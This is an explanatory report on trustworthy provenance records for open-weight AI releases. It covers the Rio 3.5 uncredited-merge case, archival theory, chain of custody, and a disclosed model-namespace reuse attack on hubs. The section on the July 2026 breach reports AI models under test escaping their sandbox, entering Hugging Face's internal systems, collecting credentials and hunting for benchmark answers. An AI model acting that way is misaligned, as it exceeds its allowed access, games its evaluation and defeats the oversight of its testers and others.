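# Trustworthy Provenance Records for Open-Weight AI Model Releases

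## What an open-weight release contains and what its record claims

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its code and data are public. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. Developers usually distribute them through a model-hosting site, or hub, such as Hugging Face, and publish statements about who made the model, which earlier models and data it came from, and how it scored on tests. These statements and the documents behind them form the release's provenance record. Usually the publisher alone writes that record, and anyone who downloads the model has to decide how much of it to believe.

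### The Rio 3.5 release

In June 2026 IplanRio, the municipal IT company of Rio de Janeiro, published Rio 3.5 Open 397B, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on Hugging Face. The release included a model card, a document in which the publisher describes a model's origin, uses, tests and limits. Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, a third party's copy of the release, preserves the first version of the card. In that version IplanRio described the model as "frontier-class", developed by IplanRio itself and "post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", which belongs to the Qwen model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. IplanRio thanked the Qwen team and named no other parent model. The card also included a table of gains over Qwen, such as a score of 70.8 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line.

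Nex-AGI, a laboratory at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, objected on 14 June in a public complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub. Writing for the laboratory, the user 00INDEX (2026) reported that Rio's weights were a direct blend of about 0.6 Nex-N2-Pro, the laboratory's own open-weight model, and 0.4 Qwen3.5. Nex-AGI found no sign that IplanRio had trained anything.

The laboratory had two kinds of evidence, and AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a programmer's review, gives the figures for both. IplanRio's service opened each conversation with a hidden instruction, "You are Rio". Nex-AGI removed the instruction and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. "Nex" appeared in 95 of the answers and "Rio" in none. This is suggestive, but AkitaOnRails points out that a model can also pick up another model's name from its training data.

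The weights are stronger evidence. Nex-AGI regressed the difference between Rio's and Qwen's weights on the difference between Nex's and Qwen's, and found nearly the same share of Nex throughout the network: 0.571 in the expert sub-networks that hold most of the parameters, 0.574 in the output layer, and about 0.585 in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. The two sets of differences also pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) between 0.984 and 0.993. Some resemblance was expected because Nex-N2-Pro itself descends from Qwen3.5, but two teams that tune the same model separately would normally move its weights in different directions.

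Nex-AGI was an interested party, and AkitaOnRails did not rerun the analysis, but IplanRio conceded the central point about an hour after the accusation, by AkitaOnRails' estimate. It replaced the whole model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, with a few sentences describing a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen3.5 and a further stage of training from "a stronger model". According to the new card, staff uploaded the merged files by mistake in place of the final model. IplanRio apologised and promised to upload the correct model as soon as possible, but the rewritten card does not contain it. IplanRio also removed many of the weight files. *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that the company also confirmed the merge to the press and blamed the missing credit on human error.

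The wrong-file account may be true, and it would explain why outsiders found a plain blend when the card had led them to expect a trained model. It does not explain why the first card omitted Nex. IplanRio now describes the final model as descending from Nex too, so the card would have been incomplete with either set of files.

The omission also changed the meaning of the test scores. Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro*, the card of the uncredited parent, reports 75.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Rio's first card showed a gain of 18.3 points over the base model, but Rio's score is 4.5 points below Nex-N2-Pro's. Both publishers reported their own results, possibly under different test conditions, so the exact gap deserves little weight. IplanRio has not made clear which files it tested. If the scores belong to the final model, the table described a model that nobody could download.

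### The files in a release

Weight files make up most of a release. Rio's weights filled nearly a hundred files, each holding large, named arrays of numbers called tensors. The numbers are useless without further information, so a small configuration file gives the architecture, which is the type of network and the number and width of its layers. A tokenizer splits text into the units the model processes, called tokens, and assigns each a number.

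A chat template arranges a conversation into the format used in the model's training. It can also insert standing instructions, which makes it part of the provenance record, although few users ever open it. The developer tarruda published a compressed version of Rio, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, with Qwen's chat template because the original template contained misleading information about how IplanRio had trained the model.

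The licence sets out what others may do with the files. Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen3.5 both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them, so IplanRio did not need to ask permission. Apache 2.0 does require redistributors to include the licence text, mark modified files and keep existing attribution notices. IplanRio released Rio under the MIT licence instead and did not credit Nex. AkitaOnRails sees a possible compliance problem in this, in addition to the discourtesy.

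The last item is the model card, which usually includes a few machine-readable fields as well as prose. In one of them, the publisher names the base model, whose weights the new model started from, and hubs use this field to draw family trees. The hosting company FriendliAI's page, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, accordingly lists Rio as a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5 and has no entry for Nex.

In two cases besides Rio, technical details gave outsiders a clue to the model's origin that the announcement lacked. In March, Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, developed under a government-backed programme, and on the model card it credited "the best from the open-source community". According to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), developers found the model type "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file within hours, which pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rakuten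 had also replaced DeepSeek's licence file with its own, and later added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. In September, HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, introduced HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that its parameter counts, 428 billion in total and 23 billion active at a time, matched those of MiniMax M3, a Chinese model. Huxiu reports that the HUMAIN representative who had announced the model then confirmed that it was developed from MiniMax M3.

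No such clue was available for Rio. Nex-N2-Pro has the same architecture as Qwen3.5, so a configuration file that fits one fits the other, and only the weights could distinguish the two models.

### How one model comes from another

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. The most common method is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new examples. This shifts the weights by small amounts. "Post-training", the word in Rio's first card, covers fine-tuning and related methods. Post-training takes data, computing power and repeated evaluation, and it is expensive for a model of 397 billion parameters.

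Merging involves no training at all. In its simplest form a script takes two models of identical shape and computes a weighted average for every parameter:

merged weight = α × (weight in model A) + (1 − α) × (weight in model B)

With α = 0.6, a parameter that is 0.20 in model A and 0.10 in model B becomes 0.16. The merged model can combine abilities of both parents or be worse than either, and the developer has to test it to find out. Handling files this large takes work, but it costs a tiny fraction of what training costs, so the difference between "post-trained" and "merged" mattered to people who wanted to know what the city had achieved.

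Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. At the common 16 bits per weight, 397 billion weights take up about 794 gigabytes. The smallest of tarruda's versions of Rio uses 2.46 bits per weight and takes up roughly 122 gigabytes, which is small enough for a powerful home computer. Rounding this heavily changes nearly every stored number and can change the model's behaviour.

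Distillation transfers abilities by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, without copying the teacher's weights. In the on-policy variant, which IplanRio says it used for the final Rio, the student generates its own answers and learns from the teacher's assessment of them. Because no weights are copied, a weight comparison like Nex-AGI's would not identify the teacher model, which IplanRio has not named.

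Developers can apply these operations one after another. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5, Nex-AGI fine-tuned it into Nex-N2-Pro, IplanRio merged the two, and tarruda quantized the merge. A model's lineage is its whole chain of ancestors. Qwen3.5 appears twice in Rio's lineage, once as a direct parent and once through Nex-N2-Pro.

Specifying which link in such a chain a statement refers to requires a way to identify an exact set of files, and a hash provides one. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 function returns 64 characters however large the file is. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A downloader can therefore compute a file's hash and compare it with the value the publisher announced.

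A match proves that the two files are the same. It does not show where the file came from. Because similar files have unrelated hashes, comparing hashes also cannot show that a quantized copy descends from its original. In Rio's case, a hash of the uploaded files would have matched even for the wrong files. If IplanRio had published a hash of the final model before the upload, anyone could have seen that the uploaded files did not match it, and IplanRio would now have evidence for its account of the mistake.

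### Claims about lineage, data and safety

A provenance record contains several kinds of claims, and different people depend on them. Lineage claims cover which models a release descends from and what its maker did to them. Upstream developers such as Nex-AGI rely on these claims for credit. Companies need them to work out which licences they must follow, and security staff need them to trace which derivatives may have inherited a flaw found in a base model. The public also had a stake in Rio's lineage, because IplanRio presented the model as a step towards technological independence for the city.

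Claims about data sources describe what a model was trained on. They matter to writers whose work a developer may have used and to people whose personal details may be in the data. Testers also rely on them, because a high score means little if the training data included the test questions. Rio's first card had nothing on training data, and the rewritten one refers only to the unnamed stronger model.

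Safety claims state which dangerous or unwanted behaviours a developer tested for, what the tests found and what protections the model has. Organisations that deploy a model rely on these claims, as do the people affected by its output. AkitaOnRails cites press coverage that listed scanning security cameras for suspicious activity among the expected uses of the city's earlier Rio 3 models. Yet the first Rio 3.5 card reported more than twenty benchmark results and no safety tests.

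A downloader could not have learned any of this by reading the card more carefully. A card is a text file that its publisher can rewrite in minutes, and nothing in the ordinary upload process ties its claims to the weight files. What a downloader learns about a model also depends on which page they find, because copies have their own cards. The Manusagents copy of Rio still carries the original card, which lists Qwen as the only parent, while *Rio-3.5-Open-397B GGUF Quants* now carries an added warning that the parent model is offline and the quantized files are out of date.

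Each kind of claim is difficult to check independently for a different reason. To test lineage, someone has to guess the right candidate parent, obtain its weights and compare hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. Nex-AGI was unusually well placed to do this because the parent was its own model, whereas AkitaOnRails, with 128 gigabytes of memory, could not comfortably run Rio. Claims about training data leave an outsider with even less to inspect, because weights contain no list of the texts used to train them. An outsider with enough skill and computing power can repeat safety tests, but the results hold only for the weights and settings tested. IplanRio says its staff posted a different checkpoint, or saved state of the weights, from the one they intended to release. Even an honest safety report on the intended model would not have applied to the files people downloaded.

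## What archival science requires of a trustworthy record

Courts and landowners had to decide which documents to believe long before there were model cards. In seventeenth-century France, property rights could depend on an old charter that nobody living had seen anyone seal, and some charters were forgeries. Scholars developed diplomatics, the study of how documents come about and what form they take, to tell the genuine ones from the false. (The name comes from "diploma", an old word for a charter, and has nothing to do with embassies.)

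A diplomatist compares a document with the habits of the office that supposedly issued it. The lecture *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?* (Duranti, 2022) gives an example from the medieval papacy. White, almost transparent parchment suggests a papal privilege and yellowish parchment suggests an executive order, so a privilege on yellowish parchment would deserve a closer look.

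Archival science grew out of diplomatics in the nineteenth century. It studies the whole body of records that an organisation accumulates, whereas diplomatics studies documents one at a time. Duranti and MacNeil's *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records* describes a 1994–1997 project that combined the two, with help from the US Department of Defense, to work out what a computer system must do to produce records people can trust. InterPARES, an international project that Duranti has directed since 1999, then studied how such records can stay trustworthy for decades. *Providing Grounds for Trust II*, by Heather MacNeil, who chaired the InterPARES Authenticity Task Force, sets out the task force's requirements and gives a frank account of what went wrong in the research.

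### How a record can be authentic and false

In archival science, a record is a document that a person or organisation makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps for further action or reference. Duranti describes records as by-products of activity, which makes them impartial about the questions people later use them to answer. A developer's training logs fit that description fairly well, but a model card fits it badly because its publisher writes it for outsiders and cares what they conclude.

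Duranti's *Digital Diplomatics* distinguishes between a record's authenticity, reliability and accuracy. An authentic record is what it purports to be, free of tampering and corruption. Authenticity rests on identity, the attributes that distinguish the record from every other, and on integrity, meaning that its message has not changed. Reliability is the trustworthiness of a record as a statement of fact, and it depends on the author's competence and the controls on how the record was created. Accuracy is the correctness and precision of the content, and it depends on the author's competence and the controls on how people record and transmit that content.

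Rio's first model card was authentic, since IplanRio did publish it, but it did not meet the other requirements for a trustworthy record because the lineage it gave was incomplete. Protection against tampering would not have helped, because nobody tampered with the card.

A record can also be reliable but inaccurate, or the reverse. A laboratory with a careful reporting procedure may still transpose two digits, and a careless one may guess a figure correctly. Readers who cannot check the figure rely on the laboratory's procedure.

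A commission of inquiry into Canada's mission in Somalia asked for the database logs of messages reaching defence headquarters and found blank entries and missing or duplicated serial numbers. Investigators found no evidence of tampering but could not rule it out. According to *Trusting Records* (MacNeil, 1998), the lack of a standard procedure for making entries undermined the logs' reliability, and the lack of audits and proper security undermined their authenticity. *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) adds that staff tended to bypass the system because it was awkward to use. An AI laboratory in which anyone on the team can overwrite a results file has the same problem with authenticity, even if nobody has ever done it.

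Archivists have traditionally also used "authentic" in a looser sense. Duranti explains that archival science counts a document as authentic with respect to an organisation if the organisation relied on it in its ordinary business, even when a diplomatist would call it a forgery. Suppose a broker sends a developer a forged licence for a collection of books, and the developer trains a model on the books because of it. The licence is an authentic record of why the developer used the books, but it is no evidence that the developer had permission. InterPARES returned to the stricter, diplomatic sense for digital records because their content can change while their place in the files stays the same.

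Authentication is an act in which someone with the proper authority declares, at a particular moment, that a record is authentic. Duranti and Blanchette warn in *The Authenticity of Electronic Records* that such a declaration does not establish authenticity over time.

### Whether a model card is a record

Diplomatics requires a record to have an author, a writer and an addressee. For electronic records, Duranti and MacNeil added an originator and a creator, who are obvious on paper but easily lost in a computer system. The author is whoever has the authority to issue the record, which for Rio's card is IplanRio. The writer is the person who worded the content, and a reader would want to know whether that person had seen the training logs. The originator owns the electronic space the record came from, here the hub account prefeitura-rio. The addressee is anyone who might download the model.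 The creator is the body whose accumulated records this one belongs to, again IplanRio, which ought to hold the internal files on how its staff built the model. The Manusagents copy has the same author but a different originator, so a reader who assumes the account name is the author's will get the author wrong.

A record also takes part in an act. Some records bring the act about, as a contract does, or the licence in a model release, which grants permission. Others prove an act that was already complete, such as the lineage statement on a model card, which follows the training or merging. Duranti also describes narrative records, which people write to communicate although the law does not require them. Her examples include most e-mails, reports and websites, and much of a model card's prose is of this kind. A publisher can leave a subject out of a card when nothing obliges them to cover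 it, as happened with safety tests on Rio's card.

Fixed form and stable content are harder requirements for a model card to meet. Form is fixed if the system can show the content again as it looked when first saved. Content is stable if nobody can overwrite, delete or add to it. Some variation is acceptable if fixed rules govern it. For example, the same statistics may appear as a table or a pie chart. Duranti calls a page designed to allow updates and replacements a potential record.

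A live model card is not yet a record by this test. After IplanRio replaced its card, existing citations of the page as evidence of the original claim pointed to a different text. Duranti and Blanchette report that the contents of student information systems and several government registries in the InterPARES case studies also changed so freely that these systems held data but no records.

The publisher can correct this. According to Duranti, a creator can turn its own fluid material into a record by stabilising it whenever it chooses. For a model card, this means saving dated versions that the publisher cannot later alter, with the live page showing the latest. A hub's version history would be enough if the publisher could not rewrite it. A stranger's copy is a weaker substitute because readers have to trust the stranger.

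The remaining part is the archival bond, the relationship between a record and the others that belong to the same activity. An ordinary filing system expresses it with a classification code. Many of the organisations in MacNeil's case studies had not captured it. In a model release, the bond would connect the card to the exact weight files, the training logs, the raw test outputs and the parent models' own records. Rio's score table had no such connection, so nobody can attach the scores to a particular model. A model's name doesn't reliably identify the tested files, because a publisher can put new files under an old name, but a hash of those files would have been enough.

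### The InterPARES requirements

The requirements that MacNeil sets out are for an archive that receives electronic records from the organisation that made them. Eight benchmark requirements help the archive decide whether to presume that the records are authentic. The first calls for certain facts to stay inseparable from every record: the persons involved, the matter, the dates, the archival bond, any attachments, the office responsible, and any later annotations or technical changes. The other seven concern the organisation's procedures. It should

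- control who may create, change, move or destroy records;
- prevent, detect and repair loss and corruption;
- protect records against decaying media and changing technology;
- prescribe a documentary form for each procedure;
- lay down who authenticates records, and how, where authentication is necessary;
- identify the authoritative copy when there are several;
- decide which supporting documents go to the archive with the records.

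The more of these requirements an organisation meets, and the more fully, the stronger the presumption. MacNeil describes the standard as "circumstantial probability rather than certainty". When the presumption is weak, the archive has to examine the records themselves, for instance by comparing them with copies elsewhere, studying audit trails or asking a trusted third party. Nex-AGI's comparison of weights was such an examination, done because the card gave no grounds for a presumption.

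The three baseline requirements apply once the archive has taken the records in and begins to make copies, and it must meet all three before it can certify a copy. First, it must keep unbroken custody of the records, maintain security, and make sure that copying leaves the content unchanged. Second, it must document each reproduction, including the date, the person responsible, how the copy relates to what the archive received, and the effects on form, content and use. If a copy is known to be imperfect, users must be able to find that out. Third, the archive's description of the records must include the changes they have undergone since their creation.

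A developer who quantizes someone else's model could follow the second of these requirements almost word for word by recording the source files, the date, the method and the measured effects. The quantized model would still fail the first requirement, because quantization changes the stored numbers. However well documented, it is not an authentic copy of the original in the archival sense but a new item that needs its own record.

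Continuous possession by a trusted keeper was sufficient grounds for presuming a paper record authentic, but a digital record needs more. A computer rebuilds the record from bits each time someone opens it, and the rebuilding can go wrong even if storage was perfect. InterPARES therefore extended the chain of custody to a "chain of preservation" that also covers storage, retrieval and presentation. For a model, the equivalent of presentation is loading the weights with the right configuration, tokenizer and chat template.

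### Why archivists do not rely on digital signatures

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these bits. In *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records*, Duranti compares it to a seal because it is added to a completed document, proves the document's origin to the recipient, and has no further use once the recipient has checked it.

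*The Digital Signature Dilemma* (Blanchette, 2006) explains why it is difficult to keep a digital signature valid for decades. Advances in codebreaking may let someone forge signatures made with old keys, and the software that checks signatures may disappear. Archivists also have to convert old files to new formats so that people can open them. Conversion changes the bits, and the checking program cannot distinguish an archivist's conversion from a forger's edit, so the archive must choose between a readable document and a valid signature. Engineers have proposed periodically adding new timestamps that use stronger algorithms. This deals with weak keys, but each timestamp adds another layer around the original bits and makes conversion harder.

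Foscarini (2008), in *Cultures of Trust*, found that two public bodies had no policy for keeping signed records usable when the technology changed. One was the land registry of Alsace-Moselle, in France, where judges sign each new entry and software keeps rechecking the signatures against the database. The other was the Irish tax authority, which issues certificates that expire after two years and keeps the expired ones for at least ten.

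By the time Blanchette wrote, the national archives of Australia and Canada had announced that they would not re-verify signatures on records they received. The Canadian archive infers a record's authenticity from its place in an organisation's filing system and from the organisation's reliance on the record. Blanchette finds that archival theory fits best with a compromise in which the archive notes that a signature existed and the result of checking it. This takes little effort, but the signature is no longer the main evidence of authenticity.

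The argument from decay is weaker for a new model release, because most downloaders want to check files soon after publication and can keep the signed files bit for bit. But models are converted much sooner than government papers, since other developers may publish quantized versions within days. Quantization also alters the content itself, whereas the words of a letter survive when an archivist moves it to a new file format. A note that the original weights once had a valid signature would not show that the quantized model behaves the same way.

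The archival alternative also has a weakness, because it depends on a trustworthy keeper. Duranti wants a party with no stake in the records to convert them and certify the results once their creator no longer needs them for its work. MacNeil likewise requires a custodian with no reason to alter the records it holds. On a hub, the publisher usually controls the page and the files, and may have strong reasons to alter them. A signature or a published hash is more valuable on a hub than in a national archive, because it does part of the job that archivists give to a neutral institution.

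Signing or archiving a false statement does not make it true. If IplanRio had signed its first card, the signature would have proved who approved the card, but the lineage would still have been incomplete. Duranti makes the same point about blockchains, which are shared ledgers that store hashes of records and do not permit later changes. Someone can register a forgery, and the ledger will preserve its hash as securely as any other. Entries are also kept in the order they were uploaded, so the archival bond is lost.

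### Objections to the archival approach

MacNeil is among the sharpest critics of the InterPARES approach. Her task force built a model of the ideal electronic record and expected certain elements, such as signatures or version numbers, to correlate with authenticity. It found no relationship that held across organisations, and it failed to sort records into types with different requirements. MacNeil calls the episode a "cautionary tale about the dangers of premature universalization". She thinks the diplomatic model suits digital objects that behave like paper but helps much less with fluid ones.

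The model also included little about context, which archivists regard as central. Several organisations pointed to their audit trails as proof of authenticity, but the researchers had not asked in enough detail which actions the trails logged or whether they identified the people responsible, so they could not tell how strong that proof was. The same doubt applies to any AI developer that answers questions about provenance by saying it keeps logs.

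MacNeil still sees some use for the ideal elements, because the organisations recorded basic facts about identity so inconsistently that they needed some common list. She proposes starting from particular systems and their peculiarities, and paying more attention to how well each one tracks changes than to whether a record is complete and unchangeable. This approach suits model releases, because a card that the publisher corrects in public, with every earlier version still available, serves readers better than an unchangeable card with a known error.

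Another objection is that judgements about context are vague, while a signature check gives a plain yes or no. Blanchette sees this as much of the appeal of the technical approach. Archivists answer that the check covers only the bits, and that everything else about a record has to be inferred anyway. They have not fully proven their own position either. Duranti argues that over the very long term the only dependable authentication lies wholly outside the record, but concedes that this rests on intuition and still needs demonstration.

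### Archival work on AI systems

The current phase of the project, InterPARES Trust AI, runs from 2021 to 2026. *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) states its aims, which mostly concern the use of AI on records, such as finding tools that help archives and weighing their risks. The project addresses documentation of the AI itself through the idea of paradata. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) uses the InterPARES definition, which covers information about the procedures and tools behind an information resource and about the people who carried out the procedures. The term began in survey research, where it referred to data such as the keystrokes of people filling in a questionnaire.

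For a model, the parameter count would be ordinary metadata, and a log showing who chose the merge proportions and with what software would be paradata. The boundary between the two is disputed, and one critic whom Cameron and colleagues cite considers "paradata" needless jargon. Whichever term is used, a description of a finished model leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge how it was made.

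Deciding which of these documents to keep is still an open problem. *Navigating accountability* (Cameron, Franks and colleagues, 2025) examines AI laws and frameworks from the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Singapore. These texts clearly describe activities that imply record-keeping, but the researchers had difficulty identifying which specific documents would be sufficient evidence of accountable practice.

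Archivists have become more willing to work with signed provenance data. Murray and Sternfeld (2026) wrote *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which urges libraries, archives and museums to act, on behalf of a group that works with C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed histories to media files. Their recommendations include pressing industry for provenance data that is open and independent of any one vendor.

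### Seven criteria for a model release

The seven criteria in the table are a synthesis, since none of these works contains a checklist for open-weight models. Identity, integrity, links, custody and durability are adapted from the InterPARES requirements, while reliability and accuracy come from Duranti's definitions.

| Criterion | Question to ask of a model release | Main source |
|---|---|---|
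| Identity | Exactly which files does the record describe, and who issued them and when? | First benchmark requirement, in MacNeil |
| Integrity | Could a downloader detect a change to the files or to the statements about them? | Definition of integrity and the benchmark requirement on loss and corruption, in MacNeil |
| Reliability | Was the person who made each statement in a position to know, and under what controls did they make it? | Definition in Duranti |
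| Accuracy | Does the statement agree with what an independent check finds? | Definition in Duranti |
| Links to related records | Can a reader get from the record to the parent models, data, logs and test results it depends on? | Archival bond, in Duranti and MacNeil |
| Custody | Who has held the files since their making, and what did each holder do to them? | Baseline requirements, in MacNeil |
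| Durability | Will people still be able to read and check the record after the page, the hub or the signing key has gone? | Benchmark requirement on media and technology, in MacNeil; signature decay, in Blanchette |

Authenticity has no row of its own because it consists of identity and integrity. The table departs from archival practice by including reliability and accuracy, because someone about to run a model needs to know whether the record's statements are true. InterPARES treats reliability as the sole responsibility of a record's creator, and an archive can properly certify a copy of a false document.

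The criteria are cumulative, like the benchmark requirements, but failing the identity criterion does more damage than failing any of the others. If nobody can tell which files a record describes, nobody can link a correct test score or a well-kept training log to the released model.

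## Chain of custody from the developer to the downloaded file

A chain of custody is a record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. Police keep one for evidence because they may hold it for months before a trial and have an interest in the outcome. An officer who seizes a packet of white powder seals it in a numbered bag and signs the label. Everyone who later takes the bag, including the laboratory analyst, adds a name, a time and a reason, so the prosecution can account for the packet up to the trial. A model file also passes through several hands before anyone runs it, usually without such a record.

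### Custody in evidence law and digital forensics

Investigators who seize a computer try not to work on the original drive. They copy it bit by bit, compute a hash of the drive and of the copy, and examine the copy if the hashes match. The international guideline for this work, ISO/IEC 27037, recommends a custody record that identifies the item, lists who had access to it, when, where and why, and notes any unavoidable change and who was responsible. Examiners also document their actions so that someone else can repeat the extraction and get the same data. Duranti, in *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics*, thinks archivists could learn from this repeatability.

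In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. This evidence can be testimony from a witness who recognises the item, or proof that a computer system produces accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person's written certificate can often replace live testimony. Rule 902(13) allows this for records that an electronic process generated, and Rule 902(14) allows it for data copied from a device or file, where the certificate normally relies on matching hashes. The other side gets notice and can still dispute the evidence.

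A gap in the record of how digital evidence was handled usually weakens the evidence without excluding it. Duranti quotes the legal scholar Erin Kenneally, who found that challenges to such evidence have concerned how much weight it deserves, not whether it is admissible. Judges tend to be stricter about things that are easy to swap, such as unmarked powder. A model weight file with no recorded hash is also easy to swap, because two checkpoints of the same model can have identical names and sizes.

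A chain of custody covers only the time since a file was seized, so even a perfect one cannot prove who wrote the file. Courts also distinguish statements that people type from records that a program generates by itself. They ask whether the person was truthful and accurate in the first case, and whether the program worked properly in the second. A model card is a typed statement, while the upload time that a hub logs automatically is a generated record. Proof that the hub's software works therefore does not support the claims on the card.

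Archives rely more on a neutral keeper than on a log of handovers. Police are not neutral, so they have to document every step. Their chain of custody also usually matters only until the case is over, while an archive plans to keep its records indefinitely. Most people who handle a model release have a stake in it, so documenting every handover, as police do, is the better fit at first, but someone may still want to check the model years later.

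### The transfers between developer and user

The file a developer releases starts as one of many checkpoints on the training cluster. Staff choose one, may convert it to another number format or split it into parts, and copy it to the machine that will upload it. They can pick the wrong file or damage the right one during these steps, and the only traces are in internal logs that outsiders cannot see. Hashing the final checkpoint before anyone moves it would be the equivalent of hashing a drive at seizure. IplanRio says it uploaded the wrong Rio files at this stage, but it has published no record of the transfer.

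The file next passes to the hub account. Anyone with the account's password or an access token, a secret string that lets a program act for the account, can upload files in its name. The hub can log which account uploaded a file, but not which person was using the account. Hugging Face stores models with Git, a system for tracking versions of files, and Git accepts whatever author name and date the uploader's software supplies. Those details are typed statements too, although they look automatically logged.

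Once the file is public, other developers copy it. Every file in an exact mirror should have the same hash as the original, so a user can check the mirror without trusting whoever runs it. A converted copy has different hashes, so the user needs documentation instead. Duranti cites two Italian writers on forensics, Ghirardini and Faggioli, who hold that converting digital evidence "modifies its nature". Duranti infers that a converted record must always come with the original.

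When a developer copies an app with Hugging Face's duplication feature, the site automatically records the source in the copy's metadata. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a security study of apps on model hubs, found 23,533 of these duplicates among 938,602 Hugging Face apps. The site does not create this record when someone downloads an app and uploads it again.

The last transfer is from the hub, or from a company's own storage, to the server that runs the model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this step in KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers. In the usual set-up, a helper program downloads the weights each time a new copy of the model starts. It requests them by a name that can later refer to different files, and it does not check the download against anything. The cluster may check signatures on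 its other software, but those checks finish before the download begins, so the server would run altered weights without warning.

Kliukovkin proposes that operators write the expected hash into the model's configuration and that the helper program stop if the download does not match. Because a model is a folder of files, the hash would cover a manifest, which lists each file and its hash. In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass after the download added as much as 53%. The added time is therefore a poor reason to skip the check. However, the check happens only once, so another program with access to the same storage could still change the files afterwards. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin wrote.

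### The hub as custodian

Each saved version of a Hugging Face repository has a commit identifier, a hash that depends on every file in that version and on the versions before it. Git stores a large weight file as a small pointer containing the file's SHA-256 hash, so the commit identifier also identifies the exact weights. A branch name such as "main" is a label that moves to the newest commit whenever the publisher saves a change. A program that requests a model by name alone receives whatever version "main" points to at the time.

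The model card is a file in the repository, so a commit identifier also ties a specific version of the card to specific weights. If a citation includes the identifier, readers can still find the original wording after an edit like IplanRio's, provided the old commit still exists. Most readers see only the latest card, which may be much newer than the weights. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites research on Hugging Face showing that as repositories aged, changes to weights became less common relative to edits of documentation and configuration.

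Publishers can also remove the history. Hugging Face's programming tools include a command that irreversibly collapses all the commits on a branch into one. Owners can delete a whole model too, and *You can now delete a model from the website!*, Hugging Face's announcement of that feature, warns that deletion cannot be undone. There are good reasons to allow this, such as removing personal data uploaded by accident. But a hub designed to let publishers alter their records does not perform the archival role, even if it is neutral about a model's content.

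Deleting an account creates a further risk. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and a model name. After an author deleted an account, anyone could register the old account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) studied this for the security company Palo Alto Networks in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

The danger is hardest to notice when the author has moved the models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same programs receive the attacker's model, with no interruption to alert anyone. If the author deleted the account without moving the models, the programs fail until someone registers the name, which gives their users some warning.

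Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two commercial services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still listed models published under abandoned account names. For each test, the researchers registered one of these names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to them. Each service deployed the model, giving the researchers access to the environment where it ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

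Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but reported no fix by either company and considered the risk still present in September 2025. GitHub also recycles names, making a deleted user's name available to anyone after 90 days, according to its *Personal account reference*. A waiting period helps people who notice that a model has gone, but it does little for a project that nobody maintains.

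Some app addresses can be reused even if nobody takes over the old account name. Hugging Face joins the owner's name and the app's name with a hyphen to form the app's web address, so different pairs of names can produce the same address. *Your Space is My Zone* recorded 5,069 deleted apps over 30 days in 2025 and found nine outside websites that still embedded a deleted app whose address an attacker could claim. These were apps, not models, but at that rate, deletion appears to be routine.

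Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting models by commit identifier. An attacker who takes over a name has no practical way to make different files match an existing identifier, so the download fails instead of delivering the attacker's files. They also advise organisations to keep copies of the models they depend on, because a failed download still leaves them without the original.

### The July 2026 breach

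An intruder inside the hub could in principle alter files without taking over a publisher's account. From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models had escaped from a restricted test environment and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who was responsible, reports that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets, and that the intruder went on from there to collect credentials and move into several internal clusters.

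Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. It also verified that its published software packages and container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, were clean. The finding about models is weaker because it depends on how complete the logs were. Those logs recorded more than 17,000 events, enough for Hugging Face to reconstruct the timeline. The breach is therefore no reason to assume that public weights changed.

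A user who had saved a model's file hashes outside the hub before 9 July could download the files again and compare their hashes, without relying on the company's investigation. Hashes displayed only on the hub would be weaker evidence, since an intruder who could replace a file might also be able to replace its hash.

### Whether libraries can catalogue derived models

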